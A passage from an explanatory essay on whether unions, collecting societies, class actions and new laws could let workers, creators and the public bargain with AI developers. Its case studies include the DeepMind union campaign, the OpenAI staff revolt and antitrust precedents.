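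The objection is partly right, because even workers without rare skills needed a union that already existed and cared enough about AI to hold out over it. Axios reported in July 2026 that nearly 90 per cent of the US workforce, about 130 million people, had no union representation. Unions represented 16.5 million workers in 2025, the most in 16 years but only 11.2 per cent of the total. The share was about 36 per cent in education, training and library jobs, 4.4 per cent in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance.

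### When an AI developer signs

Common Dreams' *Bargaining to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence*, an essay inspired by the writers' strike, urges workers to bargain with employers before a technology arrives, rather than negotiate severance pay after it has destroyed their jobs. This is good advice for protecting jobs, but an employer often has little control over the AI model. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that employers remain responsible for how they use AI, though a proprietary system may limit what they or their workers' representatives can inspect. Politico, for example, could switch off its tools but could not have promised its journalists anything about how a developer would train the next model.

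Workers at ZeniMax, a video-game company owned by the AI developer Microsoft, have a contract under which AI must support them and not replace them, and management must negotiate before it introduces new AI tools. ZeniMax signed as an employer, so the terms protect its staff but do not affect the AI that Microsoft sells to everyone else.

The closest thing to a union contract with an AI developer comes from voice acting. In January 2024 SAG-AFTRA signed an agreement with Replica Studios, a company that made AI voices for video games. Performers could license a copy of their voice to the company, and they had the right to consent to its use and to refuse further use in new games. In August 2024 the union signed another agreement, this time with Narrativ, an online marketplace where advertisers can buy AI versions of performers' voices. The performers set their price, at or above the union's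 minimum, and approve each advertisement.

Both companies had a strong reason to sign because they sold the voices of identifiable people who could refuse to take part. A developer that trains on billions of web pages depends much less on any one group. The agreements were also voluntary and did not stop other voice companies from offering worse terms. Some well-known voice actors complained that nobody had consulted them about the Replica deal, so even an established union can have trouble showing that it has a mandate to bargain over AI.

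Musicians can also bargain through collecting societies, which have long licensed songs on behalf of all their members and so can offer AI developers one licence for a whole catalogue. In September 2025 STIM, a Swedish society that represents songwriters, composers and music publishers, launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' work in return for fees and a share of revenue. The first company to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up. The licence is close to the collective sale of data that Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose, but Songfox was an easy first customer because it wants to be known for using licensed music.

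Online publishers are trying to copy the model. The RSL Collective also launched in September 2025, to negotiate with AI developers on behalf of many websites at once. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium supported it from the start, but no AI developer had yet agreed to pay. A sellers' organisation can recruit members quickly when joining is free, so the test of its success is whether a large developer pays.

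Authors got far more money from a large AI developer by suing than by bargaining collectively. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This came to about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and authors generally had to share it with their publishers.

A class action works a little like exclusive representation. A few plaintiffs and their lawyers negotiate for the whole class, and the settlement binds everyone who does not opt out. A class action also avoids the risk that freelance authors would break antitrust law by agreeing on a price among themselves. But the authors did not elect their negotiators, and the class has no lasting organisation that could make new demands of Anthropic.

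The authors had leverage without having to withhold anything, because Anthropic faced enormous damages under copyright law if it lost at trial. However, the judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful and that the problem was the pirated copies. The settlement therefore paid authors for how Anthropic had obtained their books, and left the company free to buy other copies and train on those.

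## Can the people who build AI bargain on the public's behalf?

An AI developer's employees are better placed to bargain with it than authors, subscribers or the general public. The company depends on their work every day, and labour law lets most of them form a union. If they used that position to demand what outsiders want, the public could get some of the benefits of a union without forming one.

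### The case for relying on staff

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Unions for AI safety?* argues that unions could slow AI development. Engineers with the right expertise are hard to replace, so they could hold up a project that management wanted to rush. Unions also often negotiate with several competing companies at once. A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead, but if staff at every leading developer stopped work together, none would fall behind the others.

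Staff also know what their employer is building before regulators do. In *Organized Labor Is Key to Governing Big Tech*, Paslaski (2024) argues that American lawmakers usually respond to a technology after it has done harm, whereas the people who build it could object earlier. For example, they could ask for a watermark, a hidden label in every AI-generated image that would help people tell fakes from photographs. Watermarks are much more useful if all developers adopt a common standard, and Paslaski thinks unions could get workers at rival companies to press for one.

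Paslaski borrows from Bargaining for the Common Good, a movement in which unions work with community groups and racial-justice organisations on demands that go beyond the workplace. Unions in its network have proposed contract terms on subjects such as housing, immigration and the climate, and have won some of them. Los Angeles teachers went on strike in 2019, for example, and won legal help for immigrant families as well as smaller classes.

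Teachers are unusually well suited to bargaining on the public's behalf. They know their pupils' parents, both groups want smaller classes, and parents can vote against the officials who run the schools. An AI company's engineers rarely meet the people their models affect, who may live on another continent and disagree with one another about what they want. Outside groups could still help draft the demands, but a union would have to choose which groups to invite.

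Unions can also lobby for the public. The Communications Workers of America had campaigned for wider internet access for years when it asked Congress for $80 billion for high-speed networks in February 2021. Congress approved $65 billion that November. But the spending also created jobs for the union's members. For AI developers' staff, a harder test would be whether they would press for a measure that helped the public but cost them money.

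### The campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI research company, are trying to form a union, mainly because they object to military uses of their work. It would be the first recognised union at a leading AI developer.

The dispute goes back to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone operations. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google eventually gave up the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It quietly removed the promise from its website in February 2025, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

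Some employees first protested on their own. One engineer handed out flyers in the London offices, emailed colleagues about the dropped promise and urged them to unionise. He claims Google unfairly dismissed him, and Google disputes his account, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, researcher Alex Turner describes spending months trying to stop the company's military deals before resigning in 2026. He says leaders in AI ethics did nothing to help.

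In April 2026, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition, with 98 per cent in favour. The union's press release, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), dates the vote to May. But Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* cites a Guardian report, based on interviews with staff, that they voted in April, when Google was preparing a new deal with the Pentagon.

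Google signed that deal at the end of the month. It lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees had urged the company not to sign.

On 5 May the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's UK staff. The employees behind the request wanted Google to:

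- stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI
- restore its promise on weapons and surveillance
- set up an independent body to oversee ethics
- let individuals refuse to work on projects for moral reasons

Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionize". It had a point, because only CWU members were balloted. The 98 per cent result is therefore weak evidence of support across the whole office.

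DeepMind staff in several countries were also considering "research strikes", according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Strikers would avoid work they expected to significantly improve products such as Gemini. A lot of research fails anyway, so management would have trouble proving that anyone was on strike and might not notice the pressure for months.

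In a letter of 19 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through ACAS, the UK's public conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could turn to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can force an employer to recognise a union. The unions applied to the committee on 12 November.

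Staff had still not voted on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the election was coming soon. Steinhorn's newsletter belongs to The Worker Agency, which is sympathetic to labour campaigns, and the article relies on union supporters for its account of management's position.

Steinhorn puts the London workforce at 1,200. In May, Nolan put it at around 1,000, Computer Weekly at at least 1,000 and the CWU at over 1,000, so 1,200 fits the earlier reports and is the best current estimate. The number could change, because the committee decides who belongs in the bargaining unit if the two sides cannot agree. It is already doing this for UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, where the same CWU branch is seeking recognition. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) says the disagreement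 there is about managers.

To win at DeepMind, the unions need more votes in favour than against. Organisers hope over half the staff will vote. If 600 people voted, the unions could win with 301 votes, or about a quarter of the workforce.

Prospect, a rival union with more conventional aims, is also recruiting at Google. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new law gave UK unions a right to enter workplaces from 30 October, and that Google agreed three days later to let Prospect meet staff in its offices. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI for its more than 7,000 UK employees. These demands will probably be easier to win than an end to military contracts.

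### What would the company have to discuss?

Even a clear ballot victory may not give DeepMind's staff a right to negotiate over military work. Steinhorn reports that management thinks staff can bargain only over hours and holiday pay. In May a spokesperson had already described the unions' request as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The UK's compulsory procedure covers only those three subjects unless the two sides agree to add others. The four demands fall outside it, so the unions would need enough leverage to make Google discuss them.

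American law gives unions a longer list of subjects to bargain over, including "other terms and conditions of employment", and Paslaski hopes unions can interpret that phrase broadly. Courts have applied it to food prices in a factory cafeteria and to some decisions to move jobs elsewhere.

Paslaski also wrongly lists *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* as a case in which the courts required bargaining over whether to end a contract with a customer. The Supreme Court decided the opposite in 1981. A cleaning company had stopped working for a nursing home and dismissed the employees it had stationed there, and the Court required the company to bargain only over the effects of that decision on them. The mistake matters because the case is probably the closest precedent for a demand that Google drop the Pentagon as a customer, and it favours Google.

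Another case that Paslaski cites makes it hard to bargain for outsiders. In *Allied Chemical Workers v. Pittsburgh Plate Glass* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over retirees' health benefits, because retirees were no longer employees. Outsiders' interests count only if they vitally affect the employees' own terms of employment. Under US law, a right to refuse military projects would therefore be the easiest of the four demands to defend, because it concerns what the company can order its staff to do. Staff would find it much harder to show that Gemini's list of customers was a condition of their employment.

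Ordinary employment terms can still help the public. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who had taken part in the union campaign, resigned because she thought the company's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated killing. She also published her employment contract, which banned her for life from criticising DeepMind. After staff protested that such a ban could suppress warnings about AI risks, Google said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn reports that Google is also considering changes to existing contracts.

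Even if a union won only the freedom to criticise the company and protection against unfair dismissal, outsiders could more easily learn what AI developers are doing. These protections seem a more realistic goal than control over products or customers. American employers must bargain over discipline and dismissal, but the UK's list of compulsory bargaining topics doesn't include them.

Paslaski expects good terms to spread. If staff at Meta won protection for their own data at work, those at Microsoft would want it too, and eventually Congress might extend it to everyone. Meta's recent conduct suggests that winning that protection could be difficult. In 2026 it began recording employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models, and over 1,600 workers signed a petition against the programme. According to Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*,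 the company then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. But those workers had no union contract, and some of them have since begun to organise.

The Alphabet Workers Union, formed at Google's parent company in 2021, avoids the legal limits by not seeking certification. It can raise any subject, including which governments Google should work for. But Google has no duty to bargain with the union, which had only a little over 1,400 members in 2024.

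### OpenAI's staff and the return of Sam Altman

The most dramatic use of leverage by an AI developer's staff happened without a union. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, 738 of roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board reinstated him. He was back within days.

In the bargaining model, the staff had an excellent fallback because Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, while OpenAI's fallback was to continue with about 32 employees. Few unions will ever have another employer ready to hire the whole workforce at once.

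The staff used this leverage against OpenAI's board, which was supposed to protect everyone else. The board belonged to a non-profit whose stated duty was to humanity, not to investors. Many employees may have thought the board was making a terrible mistake, and the board explained its decision badly. But the employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

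The staff protest against Project Maven is a better example of employees acting for outsiders. But current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened their bargaining power. Opposition to the 2026 Pentagon deal drew 600 signatures, compared with thousands in 2018.

### Would staff want what the public wants?

Several commenters on *Unions for AI safety?* doubt that AI workers are more cautious than their managers. One, who had discussed the idea with a couple of people at AI companies, points out that researchers may enjoy working on the newest technology, want to change the world or hold shares. Some reportedly left Google for companies such as OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious.

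Owning shares in an AI company can change an employee's incentives. Suppose an engineer holds 2 million dollars' worth. Rushing out a new model would raise their value by a fifth, or 400,000 dollars, but would also create a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill everyone. If she would pay 10,000 dollars to remove that risk to her own life, she still gains 390,000 dollars. But if all eight billion people valued it as she does, the risk would cost them 80 trillion dollars in total.

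One reply is that workers should usually be more careful than management, because the harms fall on everyone while the gains go mostly to a company's owners. This is convincing for workers without shares. A cleaner at the same company would face the same danger as an engineer and gain nothing from the company rushing. However, the company can replace cleaners much more easily than engineers, so the staff with the most reason to object have the least leverage. Putting both groups in one union would help, as Hollywood's background actors share a union with the stars, but the engineers might then decide what to strike over.

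The post's author instead argues that the relevant comparison is between a company that has to negotiate with a union and one that does not. Negotiation takes time, and a union that cared even slightly about safety could object to the riskiest plans. This argument is reasonable if the union can block or delay a decision, but weak if the company can refuse to discuss its products, as US law probably allows. A union whose members wanted faster progress could also use its influence to demand it. The author knows of no union that has done so, though unions in polluting industries have often defended those industries.

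Another commenter notes that workers often act on dangers to themselves but much less often on pollution or other harms to outsiders. Recent petitions at Google fit this pattern. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports that union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures in July 2026. About seven times as many people signed it as signed the letter on the Pentagon deal. The two campaigns may have reached different numbers of people, but the gap is large enough to be some evidence of the pattern.

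Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal that the union wanted a solid understanding on job security first and could make "more powerful demands" afterwards. This order makes sense, because people who fear for their jobs are unlikely to risk them for strangers. Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' collective action at Columbia University, describes a similar history. From about 2014 to 2019, tech workers mostly protested over issues such as immigration policy and government contracts. After employers ignored many of these protests or retaliated, workers turned to their own conditions and began to form unions.

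Staff who care about safety may also become rarer at the companies that need them most. If they move to a developer they trust more, they leave fewer sympathetic colleagues behind. Recruiters could learn to avoid applicants who seem likely to slow the company down.

### How could a company get around its staff?

Steinhorn's sources think DeepMind would struggle to replace its London researchers, and Liguori argues that developers could not withstand strikes because AI systems need continuous maintenance. But DeepMind has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, and Google could give military projects to staff elsewhere, whom a London union would not represent. Similarly, a right of moral refusal would spare an objector from taking part in a project, but the project would stop only if Google could not find enough other people with the right skills.

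*AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threat of leaving also loses force as AI takes over more research. Two DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that this is a reason to unionise now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable.

Workers who cannot soon form a union could sign a pledge to resign if the company crosses agreed red lines, such as skipping a particular safety test. An outside organisation could keep the names secret and tell the employer only how many people had signed. The threat would be more credible than separate warnings from individuals, and managers would know about it before they made a decision.

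The details of a mass resignation over red lines would be difficult to work out. Mild red lines would not persuade people to give up large shareholdings, while severe ones might be crossed only after it was too late. A company could also look for ways to do what it wanted without technically crossing them. Employees on work visas would be taking a much bigger risk than their colleagues, because they might have to leave the country if they resigned. And a mass resignation can happen only once, after which the people who cared most would have no influence inside the company.

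Rival developers are the biggest problem for a campaign at one company. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have signed agreements with the Pentagon similar to Google's. If DeepMind's staff got everything they asked for, the US military could still buy AI from the others. Google's employees would no longer be involved, which matters to them, but people in a war zone might be no better off.

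Organising across companies would solve this problem, and there are some signs of interest. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some Anthropic staff support organising because they worry about corporate decisions that would centralise power. The employee also thinks that American AI workers care more about the risk of human extinction than about military contracts, and that this could lead to a separate union movement.

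But a union strong enough to stop every leading developer from supplying the military would have a great deal of power over elected governments, and its members would be a few thousand well-paid specialists whom the public never elected. Supporters could answer that the companies' executives are no more accountable, and that workers should be free to refuse to build weapons. This is a good defence of workers who refuse on moral grounds, but a weaker one of a union veto over what a government may buy, particularly when voters disagree about the policy.

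Mazo suggests laws that would reserve seats on company boards for elected worker representatives. These directors could raise questions about customers and products without having to present them as terms of employment. They would also see plans earlier than a union negotiator might. However, they would owe their seats to the staff, including those whose shares gain value when the company moves faster.

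## What would the law have to allow?

Google's engineers can legally strike for higher pay, but freelance illustrators who agreed to stop licensing pictures to Google until it paid them more could be breaking American antitrust law. Most of the people who would be organised under proposals for collective bargaining with AI developers are in the illustrators' position, because authors, artists and chatbot users are not employees of those developers.

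### Why can employees fix a price?

A union wage is a price that competing sellers of labour have agreed on. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade, and in 1908 the Supreme Court applied it to a hatters' union that had organised a boycott. Congress then declared in the Clayton Act of 1914 that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce", and in the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 it stopped federal courts from blocking most peaceful strikes. Under the labour exemption that courts drew from these laws, a union can set a wage and strike for it, as long as it pursues its members' own interests and does not conspire with businesses.

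The exemption covers people who sell their labour, not goods. In *Columbia River Packers Association v. Hinton* (1942), a union of fishermen sold its members' catch to canneries. The Supreme Court held that the dispute was about the sale of fish, not employment. Posner and Weyl suggested that the organiser of a data strike could avoid antitrust charges by setting itself up as a labour union, but calling themselves a union did not exempt the fishermen.

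Freelancers who sell their time have a better argument. In 2022 a federal appeals court protected Puerto Rican jockeys who had refused to race until they got higher pay, even though they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about pay for their labour. People who label data by the hour could use the same reasoning. An illustrator licensing a picture she drew last year would find it harder, because the picture is closer to a product, like the fish, than to labour.

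Even freelancers who escape antitrust law remain outside the National Labor Relations Act, so a firm can ignore their union or stop hiring anyone who joins it.

### An illegal boycott that worked

The leading case on freelancers who strike is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). In the early 1980s about 100 private lawyers handled most of the court-appointed defence work in Washington, DC. The city paid them at most 30 dollars an hour for work in court and 20 dollars for work outside it. The mayor sympathised with their request for higher pay but said there was no money.

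In September 1983 about 90 per cent of these lawyers stopped taking new cases. Within ten days, officials thought the city's criminal justice system was about to collapse. Two weeks after the boycott began, the council unanimously raised the rate to 35 dollars.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the lawyers with price-fixing, and the Court agreed. It was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that the increase had given poor defendants better lawyers, but it held that neither point was a defence. The FTC did not have to prove that the lawyers had market power, because an agreement among competitors to fix prices is illegal regardless. The lawyers could lobby and seek publicity together, but they could not jointly withhold their work.

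Their boycott succeeded because nobody could replace them, which is the kind of leverage that data producers hope to build.

### Two groups of illustrators

Suppose a studio employs 20 illustrators and buys similar pictures from 20 freelancers. An AI developer wants to train a model on all of their work.

The studio normally owns what its staff draw, so they cannot refuse the developer a licence. But they can strike until the studio promises not to grant one. The labour exemption covers that strike. The National Labor Relations Act also forbids the studio to fire them for striking, provided the demand concerns their conditions of employment, which it probably does, since a model trained on their drawings could replace them. The studio could still hire permanent replacements for the strikers.

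The freelancers usually own their pictures, and any one of them can turn the developer down. But if they all agree not to license a picture for less than 500 dollars, they have fixed a price, and the developer could sue them for three times its losses. It would not matter that 20 people are a tiny share of the world's illustrators, or that the developer had offered everyone the same take-it-or-leave-it fee. The freelancers therefore risk a lawsuit for a joint refusal that the law would protect if it came from people who do not own their work.

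The freelancers might instead refuse at any price because they object to AI art. They would rely on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected a peaceful boycott of white merchants by black residents of a Mississippi county. In the lawyers' case, the Court explained that those residents had wanted equal treatment and no special advantage for themselves. The illustrators would have a stronger defence than the lawyers had, but they could still lose because they stand to earn more if no image model competes with them.

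Customers have a stronger legal position. People who cancel ChatGPT over political donations by OpenAI's president gain nothing financially if the campaign succeeds. Users who withheld their data until a developer paid for it would look much more like the lawyers.

### How could freelancers get protection?

Vincent and colleagues think legal doubt may be the most basic obstacle to their plan, since producers who fear an antitrust case may not organise at all. They want regulators to publish an assurance, known as a safe harbour. This would help, but an agency cannot stop a developer from suing, and its next leaders can withdraw the assurance. The FTC took a step in this direction in January 2025, when it said that the labour exemption from antitrust law could protect gig workers who organise over their pay, but that does little for people who license finished work.

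Producers can already sell some rights jointly. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat a single licence covering thousands of composers' songs as automatically illegal, because broadcasters could hardly negotiate over every song and were still free to deal with each composer directly. An illustrators' society could offer AI developers a similar licence. But a strike works only if developers can't deal directly with the society's members, so joint licensing suits people who want payment better than people who want to refuse to license their work.

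**State supervision.** Under *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a Californian scheme to prop up raisin prices, federal antitrust law does not stop a state from replacing competition with its own rules. Vincent and colleagues mention this "Parker immunity" in a footnote as a way for American states to help data producers. When private parties set the price, the immunity applies only if the state clearly states its policy of displacing competition and actively supervises the result.

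Seattle passed an ordinance that let an elected representative of ride-hail drivers negotiate their pay with Uber and Lyft. The Ninth Circuit's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle* (2018) held that the ordinance failed both requirements, because Washington State had never authorised drivers and companies to fix the fees between them and was not supervising them. The court also rejected the claim that federal labour law blocked the ordinance. A state can therefore allow this kind of bargaining by authorising and supervising it, at least for people who are not employees. Massachusetts voters approved a bargaining law for ride-hail drivers in 2024, and California passed one in 2025.

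A model bill from Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) shows how a state might meet the conditions. It declares an interest in "displacing labor market competition" by authorising and supervising standards for whole industries, and it names AI as one reason to do so. A bill for illustrators would have to refer to licences as well as labour, and officials would have to review the agreed terms and be able to reject them. Officials can manage that for an hourly rate, but it is harder for a licence covering a million pictures and several future models.

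A law in a single state would not give illustrators much leverage either. If Oregon's illustrators were the only ones who could refuse together, the developer would buy pictures from illustrators elsewhere, so its fallback would hardly change.

**Exemptions.** Congress could solve that problem with a national law. The Protect Working Musicians Act, which Representative Deborah Ross introduced in 2023, would have let independent musicians negotiate jointly with large streaming services and developers of generative AI. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

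In 2022, without new legislation, the European Commission said it would not enforce the EU's ban on cartels against many collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone. The guidelines mostly concern working conditions, but they also cover agreements that authors and performers make under the EU's copyright directive, and that part is more useful for licensing. Like an American safe harbour, the guidelines do not bind the courts.

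In Australia, businesses with annual turnover below 10 million Australian dollars have been able to bargain as a group since 2021, after sending the competition regulator a short notice. Almost any freelance illustrator would qualify. But the exemption does not cover a joint refusal to supply, which is the threat that might make a developer listen. A group that wanted to boycott a developer would need separate permission.

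### Could a statute make companies negotiate?

Even a complete antitrust exemption would not require a developer to meet with anyone. A statute could require it, and the weaker side would then need less power of its own.

Australia has the closest example involving technology companies. A 2021 law allows the government to designate a digital platform, which must then bargain with news publishers, either individually or as a group. If talks fail, an arbitrator chooses between the two sides' final offers. Google and Meta quickly signed deals with publishers to avoid designation. In 2024 Meta said it would not renew its deals, and the government had still not designated it. The threat of compulsory arbitration produced payments that publishers had not won on their own, but only while the companies took it seriously.

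Recent American and British proposals mostly concern employers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, says workers need countervailing power as employers adopt AI, and recommends bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. The House of Representatives passed that bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did.

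The PRO Act would count more contractors as employees. These could include many people who label data for AI developers, but probably not an illustrator with her own business and many clients. The Act would also lift the ban on strikes meant to make an employer stop dealing with another firm. Hospital staff could then strike to make the hospital drop an AI developer over its conduct. The staff would have no contract with the developer, but the developer could lose a customer.

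The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, a brief by Patrick Oakford from 12 November 2026, focuses on bargaining across an industry. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a union can propose that several employers bargain together but cannot insist on it. States cannot change this for most private-sector workers because federal labour law overrides state law (pre-emption). Oakford wants Congress to lift pre-emption for bargaining with several employers over AI and related technologies.

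This would bind the businesses that use AI, but it could put indirect pressure on developers. If every hotel in a state had promised its staff that software would not record them without notice, a developer that wanted to sell to hotels would have to build a product that complied. A single hotel's contract would give the developer little reason to do so.

Oakford also discusses industry standard boards, which states can already create. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) describes them as three-sided bodies, normally made up of workers, employers and government. Ramamurti, in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, points to California's Fast Food Council, which is not a union but can set binding standards on pay and conditions. Ramamurti suggests similar bodies for programming, human resources and finance, where AI may disrupt many jobs and few workers have a union.

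A board can act without a strike, so it suits people who have little to withhold. A state could in theory set one up for AI training, with seats for creators and developers. But a board depends on the government that appoints it, and workers may have no organisation that can replace a weak representative or check that firms comply. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, calls wage boards "no substitute for unions" for similar reasons. A board on AI training would work better if creators already had associations to fill their seats.

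In Britain, *Strike while AI is hot*, from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), proposes funding such organisations through a worker support levy. The levy would build up a shared fund, and each worker would have a digital wallet to spend on union membership, training or legal help from accredited organisations. This resembles the vouchers that Garden considered for platform users, and it would pay for representation without deducting dues from wages. IPPR also wants employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, or even negotiate, but proposes no such duty for the developer that supplied the AI.

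A state could require AI developers to bargain with data workers more easily than with any other group. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Model Sectoral Law User Guide FAQ* (2026) offers states a bargaining law for workers the National Labor Relations Act does not cover. These include many of the contractors who write and grade training material. The law would need to require both the developer and the supplier that recruits these contractors to bargain, because the developer decides how much to spend and when a project ends.

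| Proposal | Who would have to negotiate or comply | Does it reach AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| PRO Act, backed by the Economic Policy Institute | Employers | As employers, and through strikes at their customers |
| Roosevelt Institute's bargaining across employers | Employers in one industry | As employers, and indirectly through what customers can buy |
| IPPR's levy and consultation duties | British employers | Only as employers |
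| Center for Labor and a Just Economy's state bargaining law | Firms that hire workers outside federal labour law | Yes, if it covers firms that buy data work through suppliers |
| Garden's platform union | Social media companies | Only if lawmakers extend it to chatbots |
| Protect Working Musicians Act | Nobody, since it is an antitrust exemption | It would permit joint talks with them |

### Would a duty to bargain violate freedom of speech?

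Garden leaves aside the First Amendment objection to a platform-bargaining law. A company could argue that choosing which posts to promote is like editing a newspaper, and that the government cannot make an editor negotiate with readers over what to print. The Supreme Court strengthened this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it said that a platform expresses itself by selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed.

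An AI developer could say something similar about how it trains a chatbot to answer. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is less settled. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did.

The best reply comes from *Associated Press v. NLRB* (1937). The Associated Press, a news agency, had dismissed the editor Morris Watson for union activity. It argued that freedom of the press allowed it to choose its editorial staff without interference, since a biased editor could distort the news. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It held that a publisher has no special immunity from general laws, and that the agency could still dismiss an editor for biased or poor work, but not for joining a union.

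A general duty to bargain does not require a developer's model to say anything in particular. Under a duty like the one in American labour law, the developer could listen to the union and then refuse every demand about the model's answers.

But the Court relied on the fact that the Associated Press kept control of its news, and a platform union would want to negotiate over that kind of control. Journalists at the *Santa Barbara News-Press* in California later campaigned for a union, partly because they objected to the owner's interference in the news. The National Labor Relations Board found that the paper had illegally punished some of them. In *Ampersand Publishing v. NLRB* (2012), a federal appeals court threw out the Board's order because the campaign was mainly about editorial control, which the First Amendment gives to the publisher. If a newspaper's own reporters cannot use labour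 law to gain a say over its content, a platform's users will probably struggle to get one from a new statute.

The objection is therefore strongest for rules on which posts a platform promotes or which opinions a chatbot expresses. It is much weaker for dues, payment for data, or 90 days' notice before a developer retires a model, because those terms regulate a business without controlling what it says. Many of GPT-4o's supporters wanted explanations and notice. A bargaining law could probably cover both, although a developer might object to explaining its editorial choices.

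Stronger enforcement, such as the arbitration Garden suggests, would also make a law easier to challenge in court. If an arbitrator with legal powers could order a developer to change how its chatbot discusses an election, the government would be deciding what the company says. A legislature could limit arbitration to subjects such as money and notice, and require developers only to consult on the model's answers.

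## Whose interests would such a body represent?

A labour union represents people who share an employer. When the US National Labor Relations Board decides who belongs in a bargaining unit, it looks for a "community of interest", which usually means similar work under similar conditions. A raise for one member of such a group rarely hurts another.

People affected by AI have much less in common than members of a labour union do. A novelist may want developers to pay for the books they train on, while a student wants the cheapest chatbot. A translator who is losing work would like AI to develop more slowly, and a patient with an untreatable disease might want it to speed up. Many people also have no dealings with an AI developer. If a bank uses AI to turn down a loan, the applicant is neither the developer's worker nor its customer, and so has no labour or business to withhold from it. Young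 children and people not yet born could not join a union or vote in one.

Nobody seems to have published a developed plan for a union of all humans. A more realistic hope is that existing unions would bargain for the public as well as their members. The recent conduct of American unions is good evidence on whether they would.

### Why many unions support the AI industry

According to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the most visible opposition to AI in the United States comes from residents who do not want a data centre nearby. Seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area, but union leaders have been reluctant to join them.

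The main reason is that data centres have kept construction workers employed while other building has shrunk. Private non-residential construction excluding data centres fell by nearly 8 per cent in the year to June 2026. In July, spending on data centres reached a record 6.5 billion dollars and accounted for all the growth in non-residential construction.

Some local unions now depend on data-centre work. In *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, Levy (2026) reports a Columbus, Ohio, union official's estimate that data centres take up at least 40 per cent of local members' working hours. After recruiting no apprentices for four years, a boilermakers' union in Pennsylvania was assembling a class of more than 200.

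Members' savings give unions another reason to want AI companies to prosper, because those companies' shares are holding up the stock market. A union that cut developers' profits could therefore shrink its own members' pensions. Sparks (2026) reports in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* that delegates of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) passed a resolution on pension investments in July 2026, partly to help trustees manage the risk of an AI bubble.

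Unions without construction members often take a different view. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed safeguards on AI. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) and Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* describe how the unions lined up:

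| Organisation | Whom it represents | Position on the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) | Electricians | Opposes it and asks members to lobby Congress |
| National Nurses United | Nurses | Endorses it |
| American Association of University Professors | University teachers | Endorses it |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Flight attendants | Its president wants a slowdown, but the union had not formally endorsed the bill by June |
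| American Federation of Teachers | Mostly school staff | Does not support it, but wants safeguards |
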